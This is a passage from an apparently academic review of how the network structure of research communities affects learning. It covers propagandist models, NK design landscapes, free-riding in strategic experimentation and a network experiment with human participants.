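Delay can do harm even without a deadline if somebody is trying to mislead the people waiting for the answer. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, based their model of this on the tobacco industry's campaign against the evidence that smoking causes cancer. In 1954 the industry's research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that emphasised the findings favourable to smoking. They used the model to study the effect of such selective sharing when every finding is genuine.

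The researchers work as before, in a cycle or a complete network, and the new method is better. Policy makers do no research and start out sceptical, with beliefs between 0 and 0.5. Each listens to some or all of the researchers. A propagandist sees all the results and sends every policy maker only those that favour the worse method. Policy makers update on whatever they receive, and they may count the same unfavourable result twice if they also hear it from the researcher.

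At many settings the researchers correctly settled on the better method while the policy makers became nearly certain that the worse one was better. Weatherall and colleagues describe a tug of war between the researchers' results and the results the propagandist selects. In each round, the first multiply a policy maker's belief by a factor that is on average above 1, and the second multiply it by a factor below 1. If the product of the two factors is above 1, the propagandist only slows the policy makers down. If it is below 1, every further round of research makes them more confident in the worse method.

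We can compare the two sides by counting each success in a study as one point for the better method and each failure as one point against it. If the better method succeeds 55% of the time and each study has five trials, the average study scores half a point in its favour. But 41% of studies contain more failures than successes, and when the propagandist passes all of those on, they add an average of 0.71 points against the method per study run. A policy maker who listens to every researcher therefore still gets more evidence against the better method than for it. The table gives the share of researchers she would have to hear for the two sides to balance (own arithmetic).

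| Success rate of the better method | Trials per study | Studies that point the wrong way | Share of researchers she must hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| 55% | 10 | 26% | 79% |
| 55% | 5 | 41% | More than all of them |

Weatherall and colleagues compared the cycle and the complete network at the first and last of these settings. With a success rate of 70% and 20 trials per study, the slower cycle left the policy makers better informed, because they had more time to learn from the researchers. With a rate of 55% and five trials, the complete network was better, because it gave the propagandist less time. Small studies and small differences also make the Zollman effect large. A sparse network may therefore help researchers most on the problems where a long debate harms the public most.

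This comparison includes the delay a sparse network causes but not the errors it is meant to prevent, because Weatherall and colleagues left out the runs in which the researchers themselves ended up wrong. Those runs were at most a tenth of the total at any setting. They also measured the policy makers' beliefs at the moment the researchers reached consensus. If the propagandist carried on after that, as they acknowledge, the stronger side would eventually convince the policy makers completely, whichever network the researchers had. Speed therefore helps only if policy makers act on the consensus when it arrives or if the consensus makes the propagandist stop. Neither happened quickly in the case of tobacco. The medical community established the link with cancer long before regulation and public attitudes changed much.

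Even a well-intentioned journalist can cause this delay. In another version, the journalist reports one result for each side in every round for balance. The policy makers still move towards the truth, but much more slowly than if the journalist had reported everything, so a decision due in the meantime would rest on less accurate beliefs.

Fewer links among researchers can also help the public, even when nobody selects the results. Ferrari, Lammers and Wenmackers (2025), in *How the Structure of Scientific Communities Could Affect the Public Uptake*, added ordinary citizens to Zollman's model and measured what share favoured the correct theory. When nobody was biased, a highly connected scientific community made the public less likely to favour the correct theory. When people gave more weight to evidence from those who shared their views, a moderately connected community did best, because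 scientists with few links had too little information and those with many spread misleading results. Adding scientists strengthened both effects, whereas in Rosenstock and colleagues' simulations, links had less effect on who ended up right in larger communities.

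## Searching for a design: when the slow network overtakes the fast one

Many researchers, such as chemists looking for a drug molecule or engineers designing an engine, search for a good design among an enormous number of possibilities rather than choose between two methods as in a two-armed bandit. An unfinished search of this kind often yields something usable, so a slow community may have produced a lot of useful work long before its members agree.

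James March modelled an earlier version of this problem in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991). Fang, Lee and Schilling (2006) summarise his simulation in *Exploration and Exploitation in Complex Networks*. Members of an organisation learn from a shared code of beliefs, which is updated from the beliefs of the best-informed members. When members adopted the code quickly, the organisation improved fast, but they soon all believed the same things and it stopped improving. Slower learners kept different beliefs for longer, which gave the organisation a better chance of combining them into a good set.

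March varied how quickly people learn, whereas Lazer and Friedman's *The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise* (2005) varied who learns from whom. The hare is a network that spreads information efficiently and starts fast, and the tortoise is a poorly connected network that starts slowly but wins in the end. A community with a deadline needs to know how early the poorly connected network overtakes the efficient one.

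### Designs whose parts interact

Lazer and Friedman used the NK model, which biologists developed to describe how genes interact. A design has N parts, each either on or off, and its score is the average of its parts' contributions. Each part's contribution depends on its own setting and on the settings of K other parts. The simulation draws the contributions at random, so every run is a new problem.

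An example with three parts and K = 1 shows how the parts interact. Each part's contribution depends on whether it and the next part are on or off, with the third part depending on the first. A part contributes 0.9 if both are on, 0.6 if both are off, 0.3 if only it is on, and 0.1 if only the next part is on. I invented these numbers and calculated the scores from them.

| Design | Contributions | Score |
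|---|---|---|
| All off (000) | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 |
| One part on (such as 100) | 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.33 |
| Two parts on (such as 110) | 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.43 |
| All on (111) | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 |

The best design is 111, but a researcher who has 000 and tries changing one part at a time will never find it, because changing any one part lowers her score to 0.33. Her design is a local peak, meaning that no small change improves it although better designs exist elsewhere. People often picture the scores as a landscape, with similar designs close together and better ones higher up, so a problem with many local peaks is called rugged.

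With K = 0, each part has a best setting regardless of the others, so there is only one peak, and anyone who keeps making small improvements eventually reaches the best design. At the other extreme, every part of a 20-part design depends on all the others. A design is then a local peak with probability 1/21, because it has to beat the 20 designs that differ from it in one part. With 2²⁰ (about a million) designs, the landscape has roughly 50,000 local peaks (own arithmetic). According to the review *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, modellers treat problems as complex when K is close to half of N.

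### Copy a better design, or try one change

In the full account of the simulations, *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007), Lazer and Friedman had 100 researchers work on problems with N = 20 and K = 5, and averaged the results over 1,000 problems. Each researcher starts with a random design. In every round she looks at her neighbours' designs. If one is better than hers, she copies it. Otherwise she tries changing one part and keeps the change if it helps.

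An example with three researchers and the invented problem shows how this rule can make a sparse network better. X starts with 000, Y with 100 and Z with 110. In a complete network, Y and Z see that X has the best design and copy it in the first round. All three then stay on the local peak.

Suppose instead that they are in a line, so that X and Z both see Y but not each other. In the first round, Y copies X. Z sees only Y's original design, which is worse than hers, so she tries a change. With probability 1/3 she picks the third part and reaches 111. Y then copies her in the second round, and X copies Y in the third. If Z picks another part, she gains nothing, and in the second round she copies 000 from Y. These are the average scores (own arithmetic).

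| Round | Complete network | Line |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.456 | 0.456 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.596 |
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.600 | 0.700 |

The line does better because Z has one round to work on a design that looks inferior. The line overtakes the fast network in round 2, while its members may still have different designs.

In Lazer and Friedman's simulations, too, the complete network leads at first. Everybody can copy the best design immediately, and then a hundred people try to improve it. The chance that nobody tries a particular one of the 20 possible changes in a given round is only 0.6% (own arithmetic), so they soon find any single change that helps. Once no single change helps, they are all stuck on the same peak, and extra time doesn't improve their design.

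The line improves more slowly but for longer. By about round 16 its average score matches the complete network's final score, and its members still have about 13 distinct designs. Sixteen rounds are far too few for the line to converge, because a design can move only one place in each direction per round, so one researcher's design can reach at most 33 of the 100 people in that time (own arithmetic).

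Lazer and Friedman also tried networks between these extremes and report results for rounds 10, 15, 25 and 55. Early on, networks with more links score higher. At intermediate times a moderate number of links does best, and in the long run the sparse networks lead. A community with a known deadline would therefore choose its network by how many rounds it had, and for a range of deadlines it would choose neither extreme.

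According to the working paper's abstract, the speed of communication over the links has the same effect as the number of links. On complex problems, faster communication raises performance in the short run and lowers it in the long run.

### When fewer links only cause delay

With K = 0 there is no local peak for a sparse network to avoid, so missing links only delay reaching the top. A researcher working alone who starts with ten of her 20 parts wrong needs about 59 rounds on average to fix them all, because she mostly tries changing parts that are already right. If the best starting design in a complete network has five wrong parts, the whole community needs only about 11 rounds, because for each wrong part its members spend about one round copying the best design and one round improving it (own arithmetic).

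Networks broken into separate groups score badly for a different reason. One group may find an excellent design, but the others never hear of it. Random networks with very few links often break up this way. A line connects 100 people with 99 links, but a random network of the same size with about as many links leaves around 14 people with none (own arithmetic). The line's good results therefore don't show that a field could lose most of its contacts at random and do equally well.

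### Why the deadline matters less here

In the bandit comparison with 100 researchers, the break-even horizon was about 221,000 rounds, or 112 times as long as the cycle took to converge. A rough version of the same calculation is possible here. Suppose the dense network leads by an average of $d$ until the crossing at round $T^*$, and the sparse network leads by $g$ afterwards. If the average score on the day time runs out is what counts, the sparse network is better when the expected number of rounds left satisfies

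$$\frac{1}{h}>\frac{T^*}{\ln(1+g/d)}.$$

With the crossing at round 16, the table gives the horizon for three different ratios (own arithmetic).

| Early lead of the dense network, if the later gain is 1 | Break-even horizon in rounds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23 |
| 4 | 72 |
| 10 | 168 |

The true horizons are somewhat longer because the sparse network's lead takes time to build up from zero, but they are still a small multiple of the crossing time. A community with an expected 500 rounds left would prefer the line in all three cases, while in the bandit case it would prefer the dense network by a wide margin.

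Two features of the design problem explain most of the difference. The first is that a community gets partial credit before it converges. The score measures the quality of people's current designs, and the line network's designs are good well before they are alike. The strict measure used for the bandit problem gives no credit before convergence.

In this model, a researcher also learns a design's exact score as soon as she sees it, whereas in the bandit she may need thousands of trials to tell two methods apart. If she could only estimate the score from noisy results, she would sometimes copy a worse design or reject an improvement, and the line would probably need more rounds to catch up. A round also represents something different in each model. If building and testing one modified design takes a year, a crossing at round 16 is 16 years away.

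The sparse network becomes the better choice even earlier for someone who needs only the community's best design and can find whoever has it. Once a complete network has settled, its best design is no better than its average. Some members of the line are well ahead of the line's average, so its best design passes the complete network's level before its average does.

The size of the eventual gain is harder to interpret. Lazer and Friedman divided each score by the highest one possible and raised the result to the eighth power, according to *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016), which followed the same procedure. This makes most designs mediocre and only a few very good. A design worth 90% of the maximum gets a score of 0.43, and one worth 80% gets 0.17 (own arithmetic). The procedure preserves the ranking of designs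 but makes modest shortfalls look large, so it suits problems where a near miss is almost useless.

### Groups with a few links between them

Fang and colleagues studied a more familiar way to organise research than a line of people who each talk to two others. They simulated an organisation of 280 people in close-knit groups of seven. Each person has 100 beliefs about the world and tries to learn from contacts who are doing better than she is. She can't tell which of their beliefs explain their success, so she looks at what most of them believe on each point and adopts it with some probability, set at 0.3 in the main runs. The beliefs come in bundles of five, and a bundle scores only if all five are right.

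The simulation then replaces some of the links inside groups with random links between groups. The organisation did best in the long run when about 10% of the links had been rewired (about 84 of 840, own arithmetic). With more cross-group links, it learned faster but ended up with worse beliefs. Rewiring keeps the number of links the same, so this effect comes from their arrangement, not their density. In a complete network, the final score was only about 36.7 out of 100.

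Too much separation was worse still. When Fang and colleagues cut all contact between the groups, the average score was close to zero. This happened because each starting belief is right with probability 1/3, so a bundle of five is right with probability 1/243. The seven members of a group have 140 bundles among them, and 56% of groups begin without a single correct one (own arithmetic). In such a group everybody scores zero, so nobody has a better colleague to learn from and the scores never rise.

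This model exaggerates the harm of isolation, because the people in it can only recombine beliefs that somebody already has. In Lazer and Friedman's model, an isolated group can still improve its designs by experiment. Which model is more realistic depends on whether a field progresses mostly by trying new things or by combining existing pieces.

The published version, *Balancing Exploration and Exploitation Through Structural Design* (2010), reports that a moderate amount of cross-group linking remains best even when problem complexity, the pace of change in the environment and staff turnover vary. That result concerns final performance. More cross-group links also speed up learning, so an organisation that has to stop early would want more of them than one that can wait.

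Jonard and colleagues provide some evidence on how the best density depends on the deadline, though for a two-armed bandit. They stopped their simulations after 2,000 or 10,000 rounds and measured the share of researchers who favoured the better option. In communities larger than about a dozen, the best density fell from around 35% with 2,000 rounds to around 20% with 10,000, a drop of less than half for five times as many rounds. The sparsest networks did badly at both points because news of the better option had not reached everyone.

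In the same simulations, networks with similar average results differed greatly in how individual runs ended. When a community of 48 was stopped after 2,000 rounds, an average of roughly 80% of the researchers favoured the better option, whether the network's density was 4% or 78%. Single runs in the sparse network usually ended near that average. In the dense network, everybody was right in about three quarters of the runs and everybody was wrong in the rest. A community that fears a unanimous mistake more than a divided opinion therefore has a reason to prefer the sparse network.

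Semi-isolated groups like Fang's also did well, to some extent, on bandit problems. Jonard and colleagues found that 96 researchers in groups of 12 to 24 had the best results at 2,000 rounds when about 10% of the links had been rewired. Nearly all of the improvement came from the first few cross-group links.

### How hard the question is

Whether the slow network overtakes the fast one also depends on how well hidden the best answer is. *Scientific Networks on Data Landscapes* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2013) measures this with a "fiendishness index". If each researcher starts at a random point on the landscape, the index is the probability that climbing uphill from the highest of those points leads to the wrong peak.

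The landscape is a single line of hypotheses, such as possible doses of a drug. It has a broad hump that reaches 0.85 and a spike that reaches 0.95 but covers only a tenth of the line. An exponent controls how thin the spike and hump are, and higher exponents make the question more fiendish. Fifty researchers start at random points. In each round, they move halfway towards their most successful neighbour's hypothesis if it is better than their own, and miss the target slightly. They don't experiment on their own, so they explore only the points where they land as they move towards one another.

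With an exponent of 2, somebody in a ring found the high part of the spike in over 70% of runs, compared with a little over 20% in a complete network. With an exponent of 3, the figures were 60% and 18%. The networks differed less on the hardest questions, because all of them usually failed.

The complete network's success depends almost entirely on lucky starting points. Given the shape of the spike, at least one of 50 random starting points lies on its high part 24% of the time with an exponent of 2 and 17% with an exponent of 3 (own arithmetic). The complete network succeeded at very nearly these rates, so it seems to gain almost nothing from searching. Its researchers all head for the same hypothesis in the first round, whereas those in a ring head for many different ones and cover much more ground on the way.

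This makes the result sensitive to where the spike is. When Grim and colleagues moved it to the centre, with half the hump on either side, the ring's success rate rose to over 95% and the complete network's to only about 25%. A researcher at one end who moves halfway towards a colleague at the other lands near the middle, where the answer is. When Grim and colleagues joined the two ends of the line so that it had no centre, the ring's advantage shrank. The ring found the spike in about 80% of runs and the complete network in 48%, at an exponent of 1. The ring's advantage therefore depends partly on whether compromises between rival hypotheses tend to fall near the truth.

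The ring also took the longest to reach consensus, and among the networks compared, those that found the spike more often generally converged more slowly. But a run counts as a success if a single researcher finds the spike. She is bound to convince the others eventually, so the remaining delay is the time her discovery takes to spread. If outsiders can recognise the discovery when she makes it, they don't need to wait for her colleagues to agree.

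In a separate series of 1,000-member networks with the same number of links, time to convergence closely tracked the average number of steps between two researchers. The success rate tracked neither that distance nor the clustering coefficient, so rearranging links might speed up consensus without losing discoveries. This evidence is weak, though, because every network succeeded in more than 90% of runs, which left little room for differences.

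### What researchers copy

In Lazer and Friedman's simulations, the members of every community copy whoever is doing better. When Barkoczi and Galesic changed that rule, the ranking of the networks reversed.

They used 100 researchers and designs with 15 parts, with K = 0 for the simple problem and K = 7 for the main complex one. They compared a complete network with nine others in which everybody had 19 contacts, and averaged 1,000 runs of 200 rounds each. In the comparison of networks, each researcher looks at three of her contacts per round. Under the best-member rule, she considers the design with the highest score among the three, and under the conformity rule, the most common one. She adopts it only if it scores higher than her own, and otherwise tries changing one part of her own design.

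Networks that spread information slowly scored higher after 200 rounds under the best-member rule, as Lazer and Friedman had found, but networks that spread it quickly did better under the conformity rule. The correlation between final performance and the longest distance between any two researchers was 0.83 under the best-member rule and −0.77 under the conformity rule.

Conformity slows copying most when the best design is rare. Suppose one researcher in a hundred has it. Someone who looks at three people at random and copies the best of them finds it with probability 3%. A conformist, who copies a design only if at least two of the three have it, finds it with probability 0.03%. Once half the community has the design, the probabilities are 88% and 50% (own arithmetic). A conformist also falls back on her own experiments whenever her three contacts all have different designs, which is nearly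 always the case at the start. Conformity therefore already preserves diversity, so adding a slow network delays the spread of good designs without much benefit.

The rules also differed in speed. In a complete network facing the complex problem, best-member copying gave the highest scores early on, but the researchers soon all had the same mediocre design. Conformity based on three contacts raised scores more slowly but ended much higher. By round 200, it beat best-member copying in every network that Barkoczi and Galesic compared. On the simple problem, every rule eventually reached the best design, and best-member copying reached it first.

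Cutting links thus helps a community that has enough time and whose members are quick to copy the current leader, but it can hurt one whose members wait until a design is popular. Barkoczi and Galesic proposed this to explain why groups of people did better in faster networks in an experiment by Mason and Watts (2012). The participants were disproportionately likely to copy a solution when two or three of their neighbours already had it.

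## Impatient researchers who can wait for others to explore

In the models so far, researchers never consider whether somebody else might do the risky work for them, though real researchers may well do so. If a colleague is about to test an uncertain method and will share the result, a researcher loses little by waiting. The more results she expects to see from others, the less reason she has to run a risky test herself. Economists call this free-riding and study it with models of strategic experimentation, in which people plan ahead and take account of what others will do.

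There is some evidence that people explore less when they can learn from others. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2024), in *Experimentation in Networks*, cite work by Fetter and colleagues on the shale gas industry, where better disclosure of the chemicals firms used led them to learn more from one another and innovate less. They also cite several studies of farmers who experimented less with new crops when they could learn from others.

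### Two researchers and one risky method

*The Impact of Connectivity on the Production and Diffusion of Knowledge* (Manso and Pourbabaee, 2026) starts with two researchers and two periods. In each period, each researcher chooses between a known method, which yields 0, and a new one, which yields 1 if it succeeds and −α if it fails. A good new method succeeds with probability β and a bad one never does, so a single success proves that the method is good. Both researchers initially believe that the new method is good with probability π. Between the two periods, each sees the other's result with probability p.

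The first period has weight 1−δ and the second has weight δ. The second period can represent all the time in which the researchers use what they have learned. Then δ = 0.9 corresponds to a random deadline with nine more rounds expected after the current one, and δ = 0.5 corresponds to one more expected round (own arithmetic, based on the equivalence of discounting and a random deadline).

Suppose the new method looks bad enough that nobody would use it just for its immediate payoff. A researcher whose colleague is exploring should explore too if

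$$\delta\,\pi\beta v\,(1-p\beta)\;>\;(1-\delta)\,[\alpha-\pi\beta(1+\alpha)],$$

where $v=\beta-\alpha(1-\beta)$ is the average payoff of a method known to be good. The right side is what she expects to lose in the first period. The left side is what she expects to gain in the second by discovering that the method is good. The factor $1-p\beta$ is there because her own success is worth nothing extra if she also sees her colleague succeed. If the colleague isn't exploring, the factor is 1.

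Solving for π gives two thresholds:

$$\underline{\pi}=\frac{\alpha(1-\delta)}{\beta[(1+\alpha)(1-\delta)+\delta v]},\qquad \overline{\pi}=\frac{\alpha(1-\delta)}{\beta[(1+\alpha)(1-\delta)+\delta v(1-p\beta)]}.$$

Below the first threshold, nobody explores. Between the two thresholds, one researcher explores and the other waits. Above the second, both researchers explore. Only the second threshold depends on p, so a better connection discourages only the second explorer.

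With α = β = 0.5, a weight of 0.9 on the future and a belief of 0.3, exploring succeeds with probability 0.15 and loses 0.275 on average, or 0.0275 after weighting. The chance of discovering a good method is worth 0.0338, which is more than the weighted loss, so a lone researcher explores. If a colleague is exploring and she is sure to see the result, her own test is worth half as much, 0.0169, which is less than the weighted loss, so she waits (own arithmetic).

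The next table gives the thresholds for different weights on the future, with p = 1 (own arithmetic).

| Weight on the future | Nobody explores below | Both explore above | Range in which one waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.01 |

As the weight falls from 0.9, both thresholds rise, so the researchers need to be more hopeful before they explore. The range of beliefs in which one waits for the other also shrinks, because later information is worth less to both of them, whoever produces it. Cutting the link would therefore bring back the second explorer over a narrower range. The range is also narrow for extremely patient researchers, who find almost any idea worth testing.

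### Less exploring without lower payoffs

Whether the missing exploration matters depends on which outcome one measures. The table shows results for the pair with a belief of 0.3 and a weight of 0.9 as the connection improves (own calculations).

| Chance of seeing the other's result | Explorers | Combined payoff | Chance of discovering a good method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.013 | 75% |
| Just under 0.37 | 2 | 0.025 | 75% |
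| Just over 0.37 | 1 | 0.019 | 50% |
| 0.56 | 1 | 0.025 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.040 | 50% |

As the connection between the researchers gets stronger, their average payoff drops at the point where the second researcher stops exploring, then rises above its earlier level. The chance that anyone discovers a good method also drops at that point, but it does not recover. A weak connection is therefore better for reliability, while the strongest possible connection gives the highest average payoff.

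Even with a perfect connection, the two researchers explore less than they should, because each ignores the value of her result to the other. At this belief, they would earn a total of 0.046 if both explored, compared with 0.040 when one waits (own arithmetic).

The model does not determine which of the two should explore, so Manso and Pourbabaee also study the case where each explores with the same probability, chosen to make exploring and waiting equally attractive. A better connection lowers that probability just enough to keep the chance of hearing about a success constant. The payoff from waiting therefore stays the same, as does the payoff from exploring, which equals it. In the example, both always explore when the connection is 0.37, and each explores with probability 0.37 when the connection is perfect. Each earns 0.0125 either way, but the chance that the pair discovers a good method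 falls from 75% to 34% (own arithmetic).

For larger communities, they use random networks in which every pair is equally likely to be linked and each researcher has λ links on average. Call the explorer's expected first-period loss $C_1$ and the expected gain from her own test, if she learns nothing from others, $C_2$. In a very large community, the share of researchers who explore is

$$\kappa=\frac{1}{\lambda\beta}\ln\frac{C_2}{C_1}$$

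as long as this is between 0 and 1. With a belief of 0.3 and a weight of 0.9, 41% explore if they have one link on average and 4% if they have ten. In both cases, the average researcher is linked to 0.41 explorers (own arithmetic).

As links are added, the average payoff in this large community rises until some researchers stop exploring, then stays flat. In a small community whose members each make a definite choice, it drops every time the number of explorers falls by one, as it did for the pair. These drops vanish as the community grows. Manso and Pourbabaee (2024) emphasized the harm more in the abstract of an earlier version, concluding that greater connectivity could lower social welfare under some conditions. In the later version, welfare falls only in small communities.

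Patience affects how much exploration a community can gain by cutting links. When researchers have a belief of 0.6 and ten links each, 52% explore if they give the future a weight of 0.9, and 8% explore if they give it a weight of 0.5. Halving the links raises the share to 100% among the patient researchers but only 16% among the impatient ones (own arithmetic).

The distribution of links also affects exploration. Suppose the future has weight 0.9. If everybody has two contacts, all of them explore only if their belief is above 0.48. If each instead has an even chance of having no contacts or four, and doesn't know which when she chooses, the threshold falls to 0.37 (own arithmetic). The chance of hearing from nobody encourages exploration more than the chance of hearing from two extra people discourages it.

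These results assume that news travels only one link. Manso and Pourbabaee also consider the case in which news reaches everyone connected by any chain of links. Free-riding then increases sharply once researchers average more than one link, because most of the small, separate clusters begin to join into one giant cluster at that point. The increase is especially sharp when the chance of success is very low.

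### Why too many links can still lower payoffs

Payoffs never fall as density rises in Manso and Pourbabaee's large communities, but in Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's model they peak at an intermediate density. Time in this model is continuous, and researchers can stop exploring whenever they like. They see their neighbours' successes but not their effort. As in the two-period model, one success proves that the method is good. A researcher explores at full effort until a certain time, stops if neither she nor a neighbour has succeeded, and starts again if a neighbour succeeds later.

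Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn call learning in a complete network fast but shallow. The person who explores longest expects no news from others after she stops, so she faces the same decision as someone working alone. As a result, the members together explore only as much as one isolated person would. Learning in a line is deep but slow, because results from far away take so long to arrive that everyone explores for a while. In an endless line, someone is certain to discover a good method eventually.

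One of their charts uses a benefit of 4 from each success, a cost of 3 per unit of time and an interest rate of 0.5. A unit of time is the average time a full-time researcher needs to get a success from a good method. The interest rate corresponds to a random deadline that is on average two units away. The table applies their formulas to a starting belief of 0.7 (own arithmetic).

| Community | Chance of ever discovering a good method | Expected payoff per person |
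|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57% | 0.39 |
| Very large complete network | 57% | 0.80 |
| Endless line | 100% | 0.80 |
| Very large random network of intermediate density | 86% to 100% | 1.20 |

The line and the complete network are worth almost exactly the same. The line always finds a good method in the end, while the complete network misses it 43% of the time, but the line's delay cancels out this gain in reliability. If the method is good, the share of people who know it is higher in the complete network for the first 1.1 units of time and higher in the line after that (own arithmetic).

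Networks of intermediate density do better than both. As the community grows, the number of links per person grows without limit, but the share of the others that each person sees shrinks toward zero. With the numbers above, news reaches everyone in the sparser of these networks after about 0.31 units of time, which is just long enough to keep people exploring. For 10,000 people, this would take at most roughly 30 links each, or 0.3% of the possible links (own arithmetic, from a formula that is exact only in the limit). If everyone follows their own interests, the worst-off member of any network can get a payoff of at most 1.20.

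Payoffs fall only once the community is dense enough that each person sees a fixed share of everyone else, however large it grows. Manso and Pourbabaee hold the average number of links fixed as their community grows, so their large communities never become that dense. Over the range both papers cover, payoffs rise with density. In both papers, payoffs are also flat over a stretch where researchers are indifferent between exploring and waiting.

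Density and timing together explain why the two models' results differ. Density isn't enough on its own, because Manso and Pourbabaee also find constant payoffs in small, fully connected communities whose members explore at random. In their model, everyone decides whether to explore before seeing any results. In Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's, researchers see some results while they are still exploring, and these discourage them more than results they expect to see later. A colleague's lack of success so far makes a researcher doubt the method itself, while a future result only makes it less useful to find out for herself. In a dense network, more of the news arrives early, so the community loses more from reduced exploration than it gains from faster news.

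The complete network can do worse relative to a sparser one when researchers are less patient. An interest rate of 1 halves the expected time left and lowers the complete network's chance of discovering a good method from 57% to 36%. Its payoff falls from two thirds of the highest possible to half, while an intermediate network still achieves the maximum. The line does about 4% worse relative to the complete network than it did before. Above a rate of 3.5, nobody explores in any network (own arithmetic). A short horizon therefore makes long chains of communication less attractive, but a large community may still benefit from having far fewer links than it could.

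The best network for discovering a good method can also differ from the one that gives researchers the highest payoffs. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn show this for a community with a small core, whose members see everyone, and a large periphery, whose members see only the core. With the numbers above, a core of one or two people ensures that a large community eventually discovers a good method, but payoffs are below the maximum. A core of four or more gives the maximum payoffs, but the community may miss a good method (own arithmetic).

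They suggest a way to tell whether a real community is sparse or dense. If a farmer is happy to experiment even though she knows that others have already succeeded, the network is sparse, and spreading news faster will tend to help. If she prefers to wait for the news to reach her, the network is dense, and more links may do harm. They warn that the model leaves out practical matters such as the higher profits of whoever succeeds first.

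### Learning faster or more accurately

*Learning faster or more precisely?* (Wuggenig, 2014) compares a complete network with a cycle and a star, in which everyone is linked only to a single hub. The researchers can explore for two rounds and divide their effort between the methods in each round. After that, they only pass on news, and anyone who hears of a success can switch to the new method.

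Researchers in a cycle explore at least as much as those in a complete network. In one example, with 12 researchers and a discount factor of 0.9, a lone researcher explores if her belief is above 0.26. In the first round, everyone in the cycle explores at full effort if their beliefs are above 0.34, but in the complete network beliefs must be above 0.46 for this to happen.

When researchers in the cycle hold beliefs that lead them to divide their effort, their extra exploration exactly makes up for the slower news. They earn as much as those in the complete network and are less likely to give up on a good method. Once they are all exploring at full effort, they can't explore more to offset the delay, and the complete network does better if nobody would explore again after a failed first round.

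Impatience narrows the range in which the cycle produces more first-round exploration. The range runs from 0.26 to 0.46 with a discount factor of 0.9, and from 0.45 to 0.50 with a factor of 0.5 (own arithmetic). The two-period model shows the same pattern, though here there are 12 researchers and news passes around the whole cycle.

The choice between the star and the complete network can also depend directly on patience. At some beliefs, the outer members of the star explore in both rounds, while everyone in the other networks stops after the first. Wuggenig shows that at these beliefs the star is better if the discount factor is close to 1, and the complete network is better if it is close to 0.

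That is not a general rule. She compared average payoffs over a grid of discount factors and success rates, with five researchers and a starting belief of 0.45. The complete network was best in 37.4% of cases, the star in 17.6% and the cycle in 7.4%, and in the rest nobody explored. The star tended to be best at medium discount factors, and the complete network was often best at high ones. With 25 researchers, the complete network was best in 61.2% of cases and the cycle in none.

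The comparison assumes that links are free. With 25 researchers, a cost of 0.001 per link is enough to make another network better than the complete network in every case, since the complete network needs 300 links and the star needs 24. Wuggenig also cautions that her results depend on a single success settling the question and may not extend to other kinds of evidence.

Seeing less of others' work can also waste effort. *Collective Search in Networks* (Lomys, 2023) models people who choose one after another between two options. Each can spend effort inspecting the second option after seeing the first. Those who see only some of the earlier choices may inspect an option that others have already found to be worse. If everyone sees the choices of a fixed number of people immediately before them, that number doesn't affect the long-run chance of settling on the wrong option. Seeing fewer people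 therefore brings no long-run gain, and the duplicated inspections cause a loss whenever the future is discounted at all.

### Two separate reasons for having fewer links

Zollman's reason for limiting links is that one person's bad luck then discourages fewer people. The free-riding models give a different reason, which is that a researcher who expects less news from others does more of the work herself.

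Either reason can apply without the other. If researchers give the future no weight, the two thresholds in Manso and Pourbabaee's model are equal, at 0.67 in the example, and a link deters nobody from exploring (own arithmetic). Zollman's researchers care only about the current round, yet links still make them less reliable. Conversely, early failures by Bala and Goyal's Royal Family turn everyone against a good method, but Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn point out that this could not happen in their own model. Some of the others would succeed in the meantime, and a single success outweighs any number of failures.

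The two problems also change differently as a community grows. In Zollman's model, removing links helps little once there are 100 researchers. In Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's model, a complete network of any size misses a good method as often as one person working alone. The difference is partly due to starting beliefs. A large group in Zollman's model is likely to include someone keen enough to continue when the others stop, whereas the free-riding models give everyone the same belief, so nobody does.

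A shorter horizon weakens both reasons, but in different ways. Zollman's researchers behave exactly as before, but the community has less time to benefit from being right. Researchers who plan ahead, however, explore less, whether or not they have links. If their beliefs are such that they would no longer explore even alone, cutting links produces no extra experiments.

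## Experiments with people working against the clock

People in an experiment decide for themselves, whereas modelled researchers follow set rules. The experimenters assign people to networks at random, give every group the same kind of problem and stop them after a fixed time to see whether a sparse network catches up before the deadline.

### A competition that the slower groups won

Lazer and Friedman predicted that sparse networks would start behind and finish ahead on complex problems. The closest test of this with people is a data science competition that Brackbill and Centola ran with 180 participants (*Impact of network structure on collective learning*, 2020). The participants had taken an average of three upper-level statistics courses and knew how to build a statistical model, though most were not leading experts.

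Participants chose which variables to put into a model that predicted, for example, a large company's weekly sales. The sales problem had 14 candidate variables, which makes 16,384 possible models. In each of 15 rounds, a participant could add or remove one variable, copy somebody else's whole model, or keep her own. If a change made her score worse, the software restored her previous model. Rounds lasted one minute, according to *The Network Structure Of Collective Innovation* (2017), Brackbill's dissertation on the same competition.

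Eight pairs of groups took part, seven with ten people in each group and one with twenty. Both groups in a pair had the same problem and the same starting models. One group was a complete network, and the other was a ring in which each person saw the models of the two nearest people on each side. Members of the complete network saw only the four best models among their contacts, so everybody had the same amount to read.

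The ring made a large difference even though it is only relatively sparse. With ten people, it has 20 of the 45 possible links, and a good model can spread to everyone in three rounds (own arithmetic).

| Round | State of the competition |
|---|---|
| 1 | The average model is 69% better in the dense groups |
| 8 | 58% of people in the sparse groups have a better model than anyone in the matching dense group |
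| 13 | The sparse groups' running total catches up |
| 15 | 84% of people in the sparse groups have a better model than anyone in the matching dense group |

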